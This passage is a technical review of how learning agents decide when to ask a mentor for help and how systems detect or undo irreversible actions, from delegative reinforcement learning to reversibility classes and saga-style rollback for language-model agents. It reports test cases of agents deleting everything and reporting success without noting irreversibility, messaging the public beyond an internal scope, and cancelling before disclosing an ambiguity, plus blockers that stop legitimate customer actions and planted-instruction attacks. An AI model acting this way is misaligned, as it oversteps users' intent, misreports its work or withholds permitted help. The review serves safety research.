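Retraining comes too late to fix an error that breaks the machine, but an agent can ask a mentor for help before it acts. An agent that asked at every step would be as safe as its mentor, but the mentor would have to make every decision. Researchers have therefore looked for agents that avoid traps while asking less and less often.

### Acting only when every hypothesis allows it

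In Kosoy's method, *delegative reinforcement learning*, the agent can hand over any single decision. The mentor then picks the action, and the agent sees both the action and its result. The agent knows which states bring rewards and starts with a finite list of *N* hypotheses. Each hypothesis describes how the environment works and how the mentor behaves in it. The method works as follows:

1. The agent picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and follows the best policy for it over a fixed number of steps.
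2. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis it hasn't yet discarded. If the mentor might take the action in this state under all of them, the agent takes it.
3. If there is even one hypothesis under which the mentor would never take the action, the agent delegates the decision.
4. After each step, the agent updates the probabilities and discards any hypothesis that falls below a threshold, η. If it discards the one it is planning with, it takes only actions that pass the check until the period ends, and delegates when there are none.

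The check in step 2 relies on two conditions. The mentor must never enter a trap, so anything the mentor might do is safe to copy. The mentor must also take a best action with at least a small probability ε in every state, so the agent sees good actions as well as safe ones.

Suppose the workshop machine has four unlabelled switches. Three run it at different speeds and one breaks it. The agent has four hypotheses, one for each switch that might be fatal. It wants to throw switch 2, but under one hypothesis the mentor would never touch switch 2, so the agent delegates. The mentor throws switch 3. That rules out the hypothesis that switch 3 is fatal, and the agent can use switch 3 from then on without asking.

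The agent delegates a limited number of times because it has a limited amount to learn. Its initial uncertainty about *N* equally likely hypotheses is ln *N*, and each delegation removes, on average, an amount at least proportional to ηε. The expected number of delegations is therefore at most about ln *N*/(ηε). For ten hypotheses, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, this is about 2,300. A higher threshold η would reduce the number of delegations, but the agent could discard the true hypothesis and then enter a trap without asking for help. The probability of discarding it is at most η(*N* − 1), or 9% in this example.

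If the designers lower η in the right way as the discount factor γ approaches 1, the average regret shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4), while the number of delegations grows as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). For an agent that plans about a million steps ahead, these expressions are 0.032 and 32, but they leave out large factors. The regret bound includes a factor of *N*^1.5, where *N* is the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses, this factor is about 32, which cancels the whole gain. To keep the same guarantee with twice as many hypotheses, the agent needs a planning horizon at least 64 times as long. The designers also have to set η in advance for a particular γ.

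In return, the agent can outperform its mentor. If every switch were safe, a mentor who threw switches at random would meet both conditions. An agent that always delegated to this mentor would lose reward indefinitely, whereas Kosoy's agent learns which switch is best.

### Asking when the nearest known case is too far away

Kosoy's guarantee covers only finitely many states, and a real-world agent rarely meets exactly the same state twice. Plaut and colleagues instead treat a state as a point in *n*-dimensional space. If the workshop describes its machine by temperature, load and speed, *n* is 3. The agent applies what the mentor showed it in one state to similar states.

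The first case is an agent whose only aim is to avoid catastrophe. Its chance of surviving a whole run is the product of its chances of surviving each step. A shrinking average is enough for ordinary regret, but here the total risk over the run must stay small. To have a 99% chance of surviving a million steps, the agent must keep its average risk to about one in 100 million per step. It never observes this risk, because people can see only whether a catastrophe happened. Its only feedback is the mentor's answers.

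To decide whether to ask for help, the agent first predicts which action the mentor would take, then searches its saved cases for the nearest one in which the mentor took that action. If that case is within a distance *r* of the current one, the agent takes the predicted action. Otherwise it asks, does what the mentor does, and saves the new case. The agent also asks at randomly chosen steps to keep improving its predictions.

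The rule assumes *local generalization*, which means that if the agent takes the action the mentor would choose in a different state, its chance of avoiding catastrophe falls by at most *L* times the distance between the two states, where *L* is a constant. If *L* is 0.1 and the distance is 0.01, the chance falls by at most 0.001. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good description would have to place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know *L* or the full description, only the distances to its saved cases. Without local generalization, avoiding catastrophe can be impossible even if the mentor follows a simple rule.

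The proof has three parts, which Plaut and colleagues call *reductions* because each extends a guarantee from an easier problem to a harder one. Standard algorithms can learn to predict the mentor's actions with few mistakes if they see the right answer after every step. The first reduction shows that an agent that sees the right answer at only *k* random steps out of *T* makes at most about *T*/*k* times as many mistakes. The second adds the distance check, which limits the harm of each mistake to *L* × *r*, so the total added risk is at most the number of mistakes times *L* × *r*.

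The third reduction derives a reward guarantee from a safety guarantee without changing the algorithm. As in Leike's proof for recoverable environments, the agent's regret splits into a loss from being in worse states and a loss from acting worse there. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent's added risk of catastrophe is small in every environment of this kind, both losses are small too, and their sum is at most *T* + 1 times the added risk.

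For *n* = 1 and a million steps, with constants and logarithms left out, the agent asks at about 32,000 random steps and makes about 32 mistakes. With *r* = 0.001, the added risk is 0.032 × *L* and the regret is at most about 32,000 × *L*. In general, both the regret and the number of questions grow as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). They grow more slowly than *T*, so the average loss and the share of steps with a question fall towards zero. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for multichain MDPs with infinitely many states. The guarantee also requires the agent to know in advance a sufficiently simple class of policies that includes the mentor's.

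### The price in questions

The exponent is close to 1 unless *n* is very small. For a million steps, again without constants, the numbers are:

| Dimensions, *n* | Questions at random steps | Share of all steps | Questions about unfamiliar states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 |
| 3 | 178,000 | 18% | 32,000 |
| 10 | 534,000 | 53% | 285,000 |
| 100 | 934,000 | 93% | 872,000 |

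The share of steps on which the agent asks a random question falls very slowly as runs get longer. With ten dimensions, it takes 10²² steps to fall to 10%. The regret bound grows at the same rate as the number of random questions, so at a million steps it allows the agent to lose about half of the available reward if *L* is 1. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when *n* is large and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

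The number of questions about unfamiliar states grows so quickly because the saved cases have to cover the whole region that the agent visits. If ten cases cover a line at a given spacing, a ten-dimensional cube needs ten billion. An agent that keeps to a narrow routine therefore needs far fewer questions. With ten dimensions, halving the width of the region divides the bound on these questions by about 1,000. Plaut and colleagues expect that data supplied at the start would spare the agent from covering the whole space with questions, and could improve their bounds significantly.

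In theory, a learner needs far less help if it can specify a policy and receive a record of what happens when it is carried out, as Maillard and colleagues (2019) propose in *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*. Their algorithm achieves a form of regret that grows as √*T* in a large class of multichain MDPs, and the records it requests contain only about log *T* steps. For a million steps, √*T* is 1,000 and log *T* is about 14. In small grid worlds, the algorithm did better than standard optimistic algorithms. But as Plaut and colleagues point out, its bound applies only to finitely many states, grows in proportion to their number and depends on a property of the particular environment. Somebody also has to try the requested policies where a trap does no lasting harm, such as on a scrap machine or in an accurate simulator.

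### An agent that assumes the worst

An agent can also decide when to ask without a finite list of hypotheses or a measure of distance. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that can consider every computable environment. It adds these environments to a set, most probable first, until the set accounts for more than a share β of its belief, say 95%. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across that set.

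Such an agent wouldn't explore much by itself, so the mentor demonstrates better ways of acting. At each step, the agent samples one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn if both were true. The agent asks the mentor for help if that amount exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero.

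In the long run, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's, and its probability of asking for help falls to zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and one that earns 1/2, the agent eventually takes the better action more than half the time.

The pessimistic agent's safety guarantee covers events that have never happened before. For any such event, there is a copy of the true environment in which all rewards are zero forever once the event occurs. Until then, the copy fits every observation as well as the true environment does. If β is high enough that the agent still considers this copy, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks for help. The Try Everything Lemma reverses this construction so that an untried action might lead to heaven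 instead of hell, and the agent there has to test every action.

The probability that the agent ever causes the event first is at most (1 − β)/*w*, where *w* is the prior probability of the copy. If *w* is 0.1%, β has to be 99.995% to bring this bound down to 5%. Nobody has to describe the event in advance, or even recognise it when it happens, provided that a program within certain limits of time and memory could detect it. But the theorem applies equally to harmful and useful events, so a very pessimistic agent also leaves useful new things to its mentor.

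Cohen and Hutter's agent is an ideal that can be computed only for very simple sets of hypotheses. There is no bound on how long it takes to reach the mentor's level. Its reward guarantee is also lenient because it compares the agent with the mentor only from the agent's current situation, whereas Plaut and colleagues compare them from the start.

### When the mentor or the learner falls short

A mentor's mistake can do more harm through the agent than directly. Suppose a switch breaks a machine one time in 100, and Kosoy's mentor throws it once by accident without any damage. The agent assumes that the mentor never takes a dangerous action, so it rules out every hypothesis under which the switch is dangerous, including the true one. It can then throw the switch freely, and after 100 throws the probability that the machine has broken is 63%. In Cohen and Hutter's method, the mentor's accident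 sets a precedent, and the theorem no longer covers that event.

Plaut and colleagues allow the mentor to be imperfect, but they guarantee only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor. A mentor with a one in a million risk of catastrophe per step has a 37% chance of surviving a million steps, and an agent with the same chance meets their standard. Their result is therefore most useful where people already do the task safely and the aim is to save their time. It gives less assurance for tasks that people regularly fail at or have never done.

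A mentor may also be unable to judge what the agent proposes. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may fail to recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never take those actions by accident. So it matters whether the mentor chooses the action or only approves it. The mentor chooses in all three methods that use one, but software agents often ask for approval instead. For example, *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system that proposes an action, such as uploading a file, and lets the user approve or reject it. The user then has to understand the agent's plan, and the theorems don't cover that case.

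All three methods also assume that the situation stays the same until the answer arrives. A car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres in a second, so a backup driver who takes a few seconds to respond is no help in an emergency. If the workshop machine can safely stand idle and each answer takes ten steps, the 32,000 random questions in the one-dimensional case add 320,000 idle steps. Pausing in the middle of an operation may not be safe for the patient. When waiting is unsafe, the agent has to ask before the situation becomes urgent, and none of these methods includes a way to do so.

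The learner can also fail by not noticing that a situation is new. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm has to measure distances between states perfectly, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Building such a detector remains a major open problem. If a detector missed one in 100 of the 285,000 unfamiliar states in the ten-dimensional case, the agent would act about 2,850 times with no limit on the harm. Kosoy's agent has a similar weakness if the true hypothesis isn't on its list, because a fatal action can then be safe under every surviving hypothesis.

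*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) studies a setting closer to that of language models. A small model estimates its chance of success from signs of uncertainty in its own output, and hands the task to a stronger model when the expected benefit justifies it. The method has a regret bound that depends on *calibration*, meaning that the model succeeds on about 90% of the tasks where it estimates a 90% chance of success. In simulations, the method failed when the estimates were poorly calibrated. Whether the uncertainty signals in current language models are good enough is an open question. The stronger model may also miss the same traps as the smaller one, in which case asking it doesn't reduce the danger.

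### Do language-model agents ask at the right moments?

How sure an agent should be before acting without help depends on how bad an error would be. If asking carries a loss of 1 and a wrong action a loss of 10, the agent should act alone only when it is at least 90% sure. If a wrong action carries a loss of 10,000, it should be at least 99.99% sure. An agent that acts because it is 99.99% sure, but is right only 99% of the time, loses an average of 100 per decision, compared with 1 for asking.

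*Act or Escalate?* (2026) tested how confident language models must be before they make a prediction themselves instead of passing the case on. This threshold varied widely, even between models of the same family. It differed by 25 percentage points between two sizes of Qwen3.5 and by 38 between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, and neither size nor architecture predicted which model's threshold would be higher. The models also misjudged their own accuracy, and in some families one size overestimated its accuracy while another underestimated it. If a company replaces one model with another, the new model may therefore pass on far more or far fewer cases under the same instructions.

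The study also found that these faults can be corrected. When the models had time to reason and the instructions spelled out the costs, their choices were close to optimal. Further training on examples improved their choices again, and the improvement carried over to new subjects and costs. But every task was a prediction with two possible answers, while an agent working on a computer also has to notice that it is facing a decision.

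*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests agents on tasks with known obstacles that only an outside answer can remove. Another language model plays the human and gives the missing information if a question addresses one of the obstacles. Otherwise, it replies that the question is irrelevant. The score, Ask-F1, combines the share of questions that were relevant with the share of obstacles they resolved, so an agent scores poorly if it never asks or if it asks about everything.

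This balance suits ordinary work better than work with traps. Suppose a task has four obstacles. One agent asks three questions, each of which resolves an obstacle, and scores 0.86. Another asks eight questions, half of them irrelevant, but resolves all four obstacles and scores 0.67. If the obstacle the first agent missed conceals a trap, the second agent is a much better choice despite its lower score.

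In tests, agents have also taken drastic actions without asking. In one case in *AgentAbstain* (2026), the instructions escalated from archiving a limited set of items to deleting everything. The agent deleted everything and reported success, without mentioning that the deletion was irreversible. In another case, the agent sent a message to the general public after a request that had started as an internal analysis. Both cases show that an agent can treat an explicit instruction as sufficient permission, even when the instruction looks like a mistake. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

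Some agents tell the user about a problem only after they have taken an irreversible action. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) studied tasks in which more than one record could match the user's request. In one set of runs, Qwen3.5-27B sometimes made an irreversible cancellation. In 63% of those cases, it mentioned the other matching record in its final message, after the cancellation had gone through. The agent had found the information that called for a question, but the user learned of it too late to choose between the two records.

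## Can a system recognise an irreversible action before taking it?

An agent that could tell in advance which actions it can undo would have to ask only about the others. Researchers tried to give robots this ability long before language models began to operate software.

### Exploring only where the agent can probably return

Careful skiers avoid slopes that lead into a valley without a lift. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, turn this caution into a rule. Their agent starts from a home state, and its owner may recall it at a random time. The agent is allowed to follow a policy only if its chance of getting home after the recall is at least δ, a safety level that the owner sets.

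The agent has to account for its uncertainty about the way back. Suppose the only way out of a valley is a gate that is equally likely to be permanently open or permanently locked. The chance of getting out is 50%, however often the agent tries. A planner that averaged the two possibilities would treat each attempt as an independent 50% chance and calculate a 99.9% chance of getting out within ten attempts. Moldovan and Abbeel show that this kind of averaging can make an unsafe policy look safe.

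Deciding whether any policy meets the requirement is NP-hard in general. The algorithm therefore uses a stricter condition that it can check quickly. It first computes the best way home from every state, with a deduction for uncertainty about each move, and then looks for the most informative route that keeps the chance of return high enough. Every plan that passes is safe by the original definition, but the algorithm also rejects some safe plans.

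The main test was a simulated rover on a map of a real area of Mars, 2 km by 1 km. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it couldn't leave. Moldovan and Abbeel measured how much its uncertainty about the terrain (its entropy) fell over 15,000 steps:

| Safety level, δ | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
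| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety requirement soon got stuck in a crater, so it learned less than even the most cautious one. A rover that used the averaging shortcut at a level of 0.98 did as badly as the one with no safety requirement. A level of 1 was impossible because no route was certain to lead back.

A rover needs more than a guaranteed return. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) compared several explorers in a later simulation on Martian terrain. One that didn't account for the way back quickly reached a place with no safe path to its next target. Another accounted for the way back, but its model treated every place as reachable, so it explored unsafely.

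Unlike many learners, these rovers started with a rough map and could measure heights from a distance, so they could judge a slope before driving down it.

### Learning the way back

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) have the agent learn from practice, instead of from a map, whether it can undo an action. The agent learns a forward policy, which does the task, and a reset policy, which returns the agent and its surroundings to the starting position. While it practises, the reset policy also learns to estimate how well it will do after any given action. If a successful reset earns a reward of 1 and a failed one earns 0, it estimates the probability of getting back.

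Before taking an action, the agent checks the estimate. If the estimate is below a threshold, the agent doesn't take the action, and the reset policy takes control. If the reset policy then fails a set number of times in a row, the agent requests a manual reset.

In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without slowing learning. In a simulated task of pushing a puck to a target, the agent needed half as many manual resets as a standard learner and eventually earned as much reward. A simulated runner on a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets as the standard learner and earned more reward, probably because it spent less time stuck at the bottom.

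The method depends on good estimates in states the agent has never visited, where a single neural network can be badly wrong. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore trained 20 networks and stopped the agent if any of them gave a low estimate. With only one network, the agent never learned the pushing task and still needed many resets. Too much caution also prevents learning, because an agent that stays at the start until it has learned the way back cannot learn it. In the grid world, agents that relied on the average or the lowest estimate stopped exploring when the threshold was high.

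### Learning from the order of events

An agent can also look for changes that never happen in reverse. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) train a neural network, without human labels, to predict which of two shuffled observations from the same run came first. If the agent wanders between two rooms, either room can come first, so the network's predictions are no better than chance. But a broken glass always comes after a whole one, so the network predicts that order with high confidence, and the method treats the change as irreversible.

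The network's predictions give each action a score, which is the probability that the state before the action also appears after the state it leads to. This score is provably at least half the agent's chance of returning to the earlier state under its current policy. A score of 0.01 therefore means the chance of return is at most 2%.

That guarantee concerns what the agent does, which may differ from what it could do. If a robot always cleans the kitchen before the bathroom, leaving the kitchen looks irreversible even though the robot could go back. The researchers therefore assume that the agent keeps changing its behaviour and acts partly at random. If it takes every possible action with probability at least ρ, an action that it can undo in *K* steps scores at least ρᴷ/2. This minimum shrinks quickly as *K* grows. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, one push against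 a wall takes at least 17 moves to undo. For ρ = 0.1, the guaranteed score is 5 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is too small for any network to distinguish from zero. In practice, the scores in Sokoban were close to the truth, so the method worked much better than the theorem guarantees.

The researchers used the scores in two ways. The first was to penalise actions that seemed hard to undo. An agent trained with only this penalty learned to balance a pole on a cart for the maximum of 200 steps. Another agent, trained with both the penalty and the normal reward, learned to solve all 1,000 Sokoban levels in the test set.

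The other was a veto, which made the agent choose again until it picked an action with a high enough score. On a longer version of the pole task, two standard learners lasted at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. An agent that chose at random but had the veto lasted far longer. In a small world where walking on grass ruins the grass, an agent with the veto never stepped on it, even while learning to reach a goal. For both tests, the researchers first trained the network on runs of an agent that acted at random.

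### A few answers from people

In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) have people label irreversible states but ask them few questions. Once a system enters an irreversible state, every later state is also irreversible. A person can therefore find the first irreversible state by judging the middle state of a record, then the middle of the half that contains the change, and so on. For a record of 100,000 steps, this takes about 17 answers.

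A neural network learns from these labels to predict whether the agent can still recover. The agent treats any action that leads to an irreversible state as worse than any outcome the task can offer, and it asks for a reset when the network's estimated probability of recovery is below one half. In simulation, a computer stood in for the human labellers and gave about 3,260 labels for a maze and 8,748 for a running robot that could land on its back. Labelling every step would have taken 200,000 and 3 million labels, respectively. In two tasks where an arm could drop an object out of reach, the agent needed 80 and 124 resets, or about one for every 25,000 steps.

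The network also made mistakes in the maze, where it marked almost everything off the route to the goal as irreversible, including areas the agent could easily have left. This did no harm because the agent had no reason to go there, but the same network would work poorly for a task in another part of the maze.

### Putting a price on lost options

A veto treats a small permanent change like a large one. *Relative reachability*, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, instead gives each action a penalty that depends on how many states the agent can no longer reach. It compares the agent's current state, *x*, with a baseline state, *b*, such as the one it started in:

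penalty = (1/|*S*|) · Σ max(0, *R*(*b*, *s*) − *R*(*x*, *s*)).

The sum runs over every state *s*, |*S*| is the number of states, and *R*(*x*, *s*) is the agent's best chance of ever getting from *x* to *s*. The agent maximises its reward minus a multiple of this penalty.

If "jammed" counts as a single state, the workshop machine has three states: running, jammed and broken. It can still reach all three when it is running or jammed, so the penalty for a jam is 0. A broken machine can only stay broken. It can no longer reach two of the three states, so the penalty for breaking it is 2/3.

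The formula counts states regardless of whether anyone wants them. A kitchen robot that cooks an egg can't make it raw again, so in a world with just these two states, the penalty is 1/2. If the designers multiply the penalty by 4, the robot cooks only when a cooked egg is worth more than 2. A smaller multiple would make the robot more useful, but would also reduce the penalty for breaking things.

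The choice of baseline can also create bad incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, the robot receives the same penalty when a person cooks the egg, so it gains by taking the egg away. The designers can prevent this by comparing the current state with what would have happened if the robot had never acted. But if the workshop machine would have broken at step 50 had the agent not closed a leaking valve, the machine in the comparison is broken from then on, and the agent can break the real one later without any penalty. A *stepwise* baseline prevents this by using what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at its latest step.

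All of these versions require a model that predicts which states the agent could still reach. Building such a model is feasible for a machine with three states, but nobody can list all the states of a company's computer network.

### Classes for a software agent's commands

Developers of software agents have mostly written such knowledge down by hand. An agent based on a language model acts by calling tools, such as a command that edits a file or sends a message. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort these calls into five classes:

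| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved earlier state that nobody outside has seen change | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action with a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or use an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
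| R4, irreversible | Impossible | Never act alone |

Their registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. Each tool gets the class of its broadest effect, and rules can lower the class for narrower uses, such as previewing a change to a file. An unknown tool counts as R4 unless a trusted source has supplied hints about it. Classifying a call doesn't involve a language model, though AI systems helped draft the registry.

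The classifier gave the expected class in all 738 checks of these rules. The expected classes came from the same rules, so this shows only that the software follows them. Sufi also reviewed a sample of the registry with AI assistance. Of 148 ratings, 75 agreed with the registry, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. These figures aren't an error rate, because one author made the ratings and mostly approved AI suggestions in batches. Still, only one of the 31 tools in R1 kept its class, and R1 is the class in which an agent may change something without asking first.

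Waghmare and Sufi then applied the classes to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In 29 of these runs, an attacker's planted instructions had succeeded and the researchers could identify the action responsible. Their system would have paused before all 29 actions, compared with 18 for a simple rule that distinguishes reading from writing. In 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simple rule. It caught the 11 extra attacks only because it treated a web request made after the agent had read data as a possible leak. Without that assumption, the classes would have caught the same 18 attacks as the simple rule and asked for approval only four fewer times.

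Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a program that searches for a way to undo a call before the agent makes it. Someone first writes down how each tool's effects can be reversed, using five tiers:

- another tool reverses the effect exactly;
- the agent can reverse the effect while a stated condition holds;
- another tool makes up for part of the effect, at a loss such as a fee;
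- the call uses up something that nobody can replace;
- the effect leaves the system, as with an email.

Calls in the last two tiers score 0. In the other tiers, the score starts at the writer's confidence in the entry and drops if compensation is only partial. For example, a confidence of 0.9 gives a score of 0.81 with a 10% loss and 0.72 with a 20% loss. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program blocks any call that scores below 0.80.

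Kang and colleagues tested six language models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Adding a program that could block hard-to-undo actions raised the average task score in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. For the airline, four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points, but the two strongest lost 0.07 and 0.12. Those two also lost more than 0.2 points each in the shop, where the program often blocked returns and exchanges. Customers may well have wanted these, so blocking them probably lowered the scores.

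Even the gains for the airline may have little to do with reversibility. When the researchers removed every tier except exact reversal, the program blocked nearly every change, because no airline tool has an exact inverse. One of the weaker models gained 0.087 points with this near-total ban and 0.080 with the full program, each measured against its own baseline. No one labelled the 1,745 blocked decisions in the main runs as harmful or harmless. Neither study therefore measured how often its system blocks a safe action or allows a ruinous one.

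### The same command with different consequences

Assigning each command a fixed reversibility class isn't enough, because the same command may be reversible in one place and irreversible in another. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for an exact restoration: somebody must have saved the earlier state in full, the agent must have permission to write it back without anyone else's help, and nobody outside must have seen the change or acted on it. A system can't tell from a command's text whether any of these conditions holds.

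One experiment tested whether browsers could recover a draft typed into a web page after the tab was closed and reopened. Chromium and Firefox restored the text in a plain text box, but Safari didn't. All three lost the text in a richer editor and recovered it on a page that saved every change. The test set-ups differed, so the choice of browser may not explain Safari's different result. An agent that sees only "close tab" can't tell whether the text will be recoverable.

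Another experiment used Git, a program that records successive versions of files. In the registry, R1 includes Git's command for saving a version, and the documented way to undo that command worked in ordinary cases. But during an unfinished merge of two versions, the undo lost the record that a merge was under way. If a colleague had saved another version in the meantime, the undo removed that version from the top of the history and left the agent's mistake in place.

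Suppose an agent runs the same deletion command in 1,000 installations, 990 of which have a working backup. A detector that sees only the command has to treat them all alike, so it either stops 990 recoverable deletions or allows 10 permanent ones. This is the problem of Heaven or Hell again, and no amount of training on the text of commands can solve it. The detector has to find out about the installation:

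- whether a backup is complete and recent, and whether the same command would delete it too;
- whether the agent, which may delete the file, may also restore it, and until when;
- whether other people or programs have already received the result or built on it.

An agent can check some of these points without changing anything that matters. It can read its own permissions, or restore a backup into an empty folder and compare the files. But it can't check what a reader remembers, and a colleague may start editing the file just after the check. Waghmare and Sufi let an operator move an action to R1 if the system confirms a backup first, and the action returns to its original class if the backup fails. Their classifier relies on that confirmation without making the backup or testing whether it is complete.

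### Why trial and error isn't enough

An agent could try to learn these differences from experience, but that experience would have to include irreversible actions. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset. The agent that never stepped on the grass relied on a network trained on the experience of a random agent, which had already ruined some grass. The network for the longer pole task was trained on runs that lasted about 20 steps on average.

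These experiments could continue because a person or the simulation could restore the earlier state. A software agent that deletes a file in an installation without backups can't undo the deletion, and it learns this only after the file is gone. Experience from other installations helps only if the agent can observe the conditions that made deletions permanent there, as the Mars rover could measure a slope before driving down it. Developers can also let the agent practise on a disposable copy of the installation, as long as the copy has the same backups and permissions as the original.

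## What can be undone after a software agent's mistake?

People can reverse most of what software agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers who build agents on the company's Claude models. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way.

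Claude made these ratings because privacy constraints kept the researchers from reading customers' data. In their manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement when there was none. The true share with a human in the loop is therefore probably below 73%. Claude also rated each call separately, so the study can't show how the effects of calls combine over a run. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, and some probably belonged to tests with no real effect. A deletion can look the same with and without a backup, so the share of calls that were actually irreversible may differ from the 0.8% that looked irreversible.

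Even a small share of irreversible calls matters because agents make many calls. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible call in a run of *n* would be 1 − 0.992ⁿ. That is 8% for 10 calls, 55% for 100 and over 99.9% for 1,000.

Real calls aren't independent, because an agent that answers customers may send emails all day, while one that edits code may never send any. If all the irreversible calls came from a tenth of the 100-call runs, those runs would contain eight each on average, and the rest would contain none.

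An irreversible action isn't necessarily harmful. A company that has an agent email its customers normally wants them to get the email. The dangerous calls are the ones that are both irreversible and wrong, and the study gives no figure for those.

### How undo works

Before an agent edits a set of files, the system can save a copy of them, called a *checkpoint*, and restore it if the edits turn out badly. This restores only what was copied. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes software for controlling agents, notes that a local log of steps isn't enough to undo effects on outside systems. Restoring a checkpoint can even add to the damage. If an agent books a flight and its operator then restores a checkpoint from before the booking, the agent loses its record of the flight, which is still booked, and books a second one. Some systems prevent this by giving each request a fixed identifier,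 which lets the outside service recognise a repeat.

Another method is *delayed deletion*. The system hides the data immediately but erases them only after a set period, such as 48 hours. If somebody notices the mistake before then, anyone with the right permission can restore the data.

When an action has affected somebody else's system, the agent needs a *compensating action*, such as cancelling a reservation. Database researchers worked out how to organise these actions in the 1980s and called their method the *saga pattern*. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains that a saga breaks a long transaction into small ones and pairs each with an operation that can undo its effects. If something goes wrong, the system runs these operations in reverse order.

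Suppose an agent organises a dinner in three steps, and the user then decides on a different venue.

| Step | How the agent undoes it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Creates a shared page for the event | Deletes the page | Nothing |
| 2. Reserves a room for 500 and notes the booking number on the page | Cancels the reservation | A fee of 50 |
| 3. Emails the address to 30 guests | Sends a correction | Guests may have read the first email and may miss the second |

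The agent has to undo its actions from the bottom of the table upwards. If it deleted the page first, it would lose the booking number it needs to cancel the room, and the user might have to pay 500 instead of 50. The agent can't unsend the email, whatever order it works in. It could have avoided that problem only by holding the email until the user confirmed the venue.

*SagaLLM* (2025) applies the saga pattern to groups of language-model agents. It stores the inputs, outputs and reasoning of every step, so that a compensating action has the information it needs even if the agent that took the step is no longer available. It also records the dependencies between steps so that it can reverse a whole workflow in the right order. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* objects that SagaLLM relies on a language model to find the inputs for the compensating actions, and that the model may make them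 up. In the dinner example, a wrong digit in the booking number could cancel a stranger's reservation.

Undoing an action is itself an action, and it can fail. The agent may no longer have permission to cancel a room it booked, or another agent may have since ordered catering for it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that when several agents work at once, reversing one agent's changes may require coordination with the others. The paper proposes that an agent should need explicit permission for any action that lacks a compensating one.

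*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep working over long periods, found a way to roll back changes in only 27 of the 435 works it reviewed, or about 6%. None of them tested whether an agent could still reverse its effects on outside systems after its permission to act had lapsed.

### Changing course halfway

A more capable agent can't remove the fee or unsend the email. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, explain this by separating what an agent believes from what it has changed in the world. The agent's beliefs are in the text it works from, which includes its instructions and its reasoning so far. A system can always reset those beliefs by cutting off the end of the text, but changes in the world stay until something reverses them.

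Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes, from no effect to irreversible, much as Waghmare and Sufi do. When a user changes a request so that an earlier action no longer fits, and that action can only be compensated for, some loss is unavoidable. If it can't be compensated for either, no agent can fully satisfy the new request. These limits follow almost directly from the definitions. Developers can reduce the losses by changing the tools, for example by adding a cancel command, or by moving irreversible steps to the end of a task, but not by improving how the agent plans after the action.

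The classes are partly a matter of judgement. Zhai and colleagues treat a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. But Anthropic counted an email to a customer as irreversible, and POLAR, the program that looks in advance for a way to undo a call, puts emails in its lowest tier. A figure such as 0.8% therefore depends on how a study classifies actions.

Zhai and colleagues also propose a rule for handling a changed request. The agent finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new request, then undoes that action and everything after it. They tested the rule on simulated tasks of 12 to 15 steps, such as planning an event, with DeepSeek-V3 as the agent. Another language model graded the results from 1 to 5.

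| Response to the changed request | Quality | Earlier actions discarded per run |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 |
| Carry on without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 |
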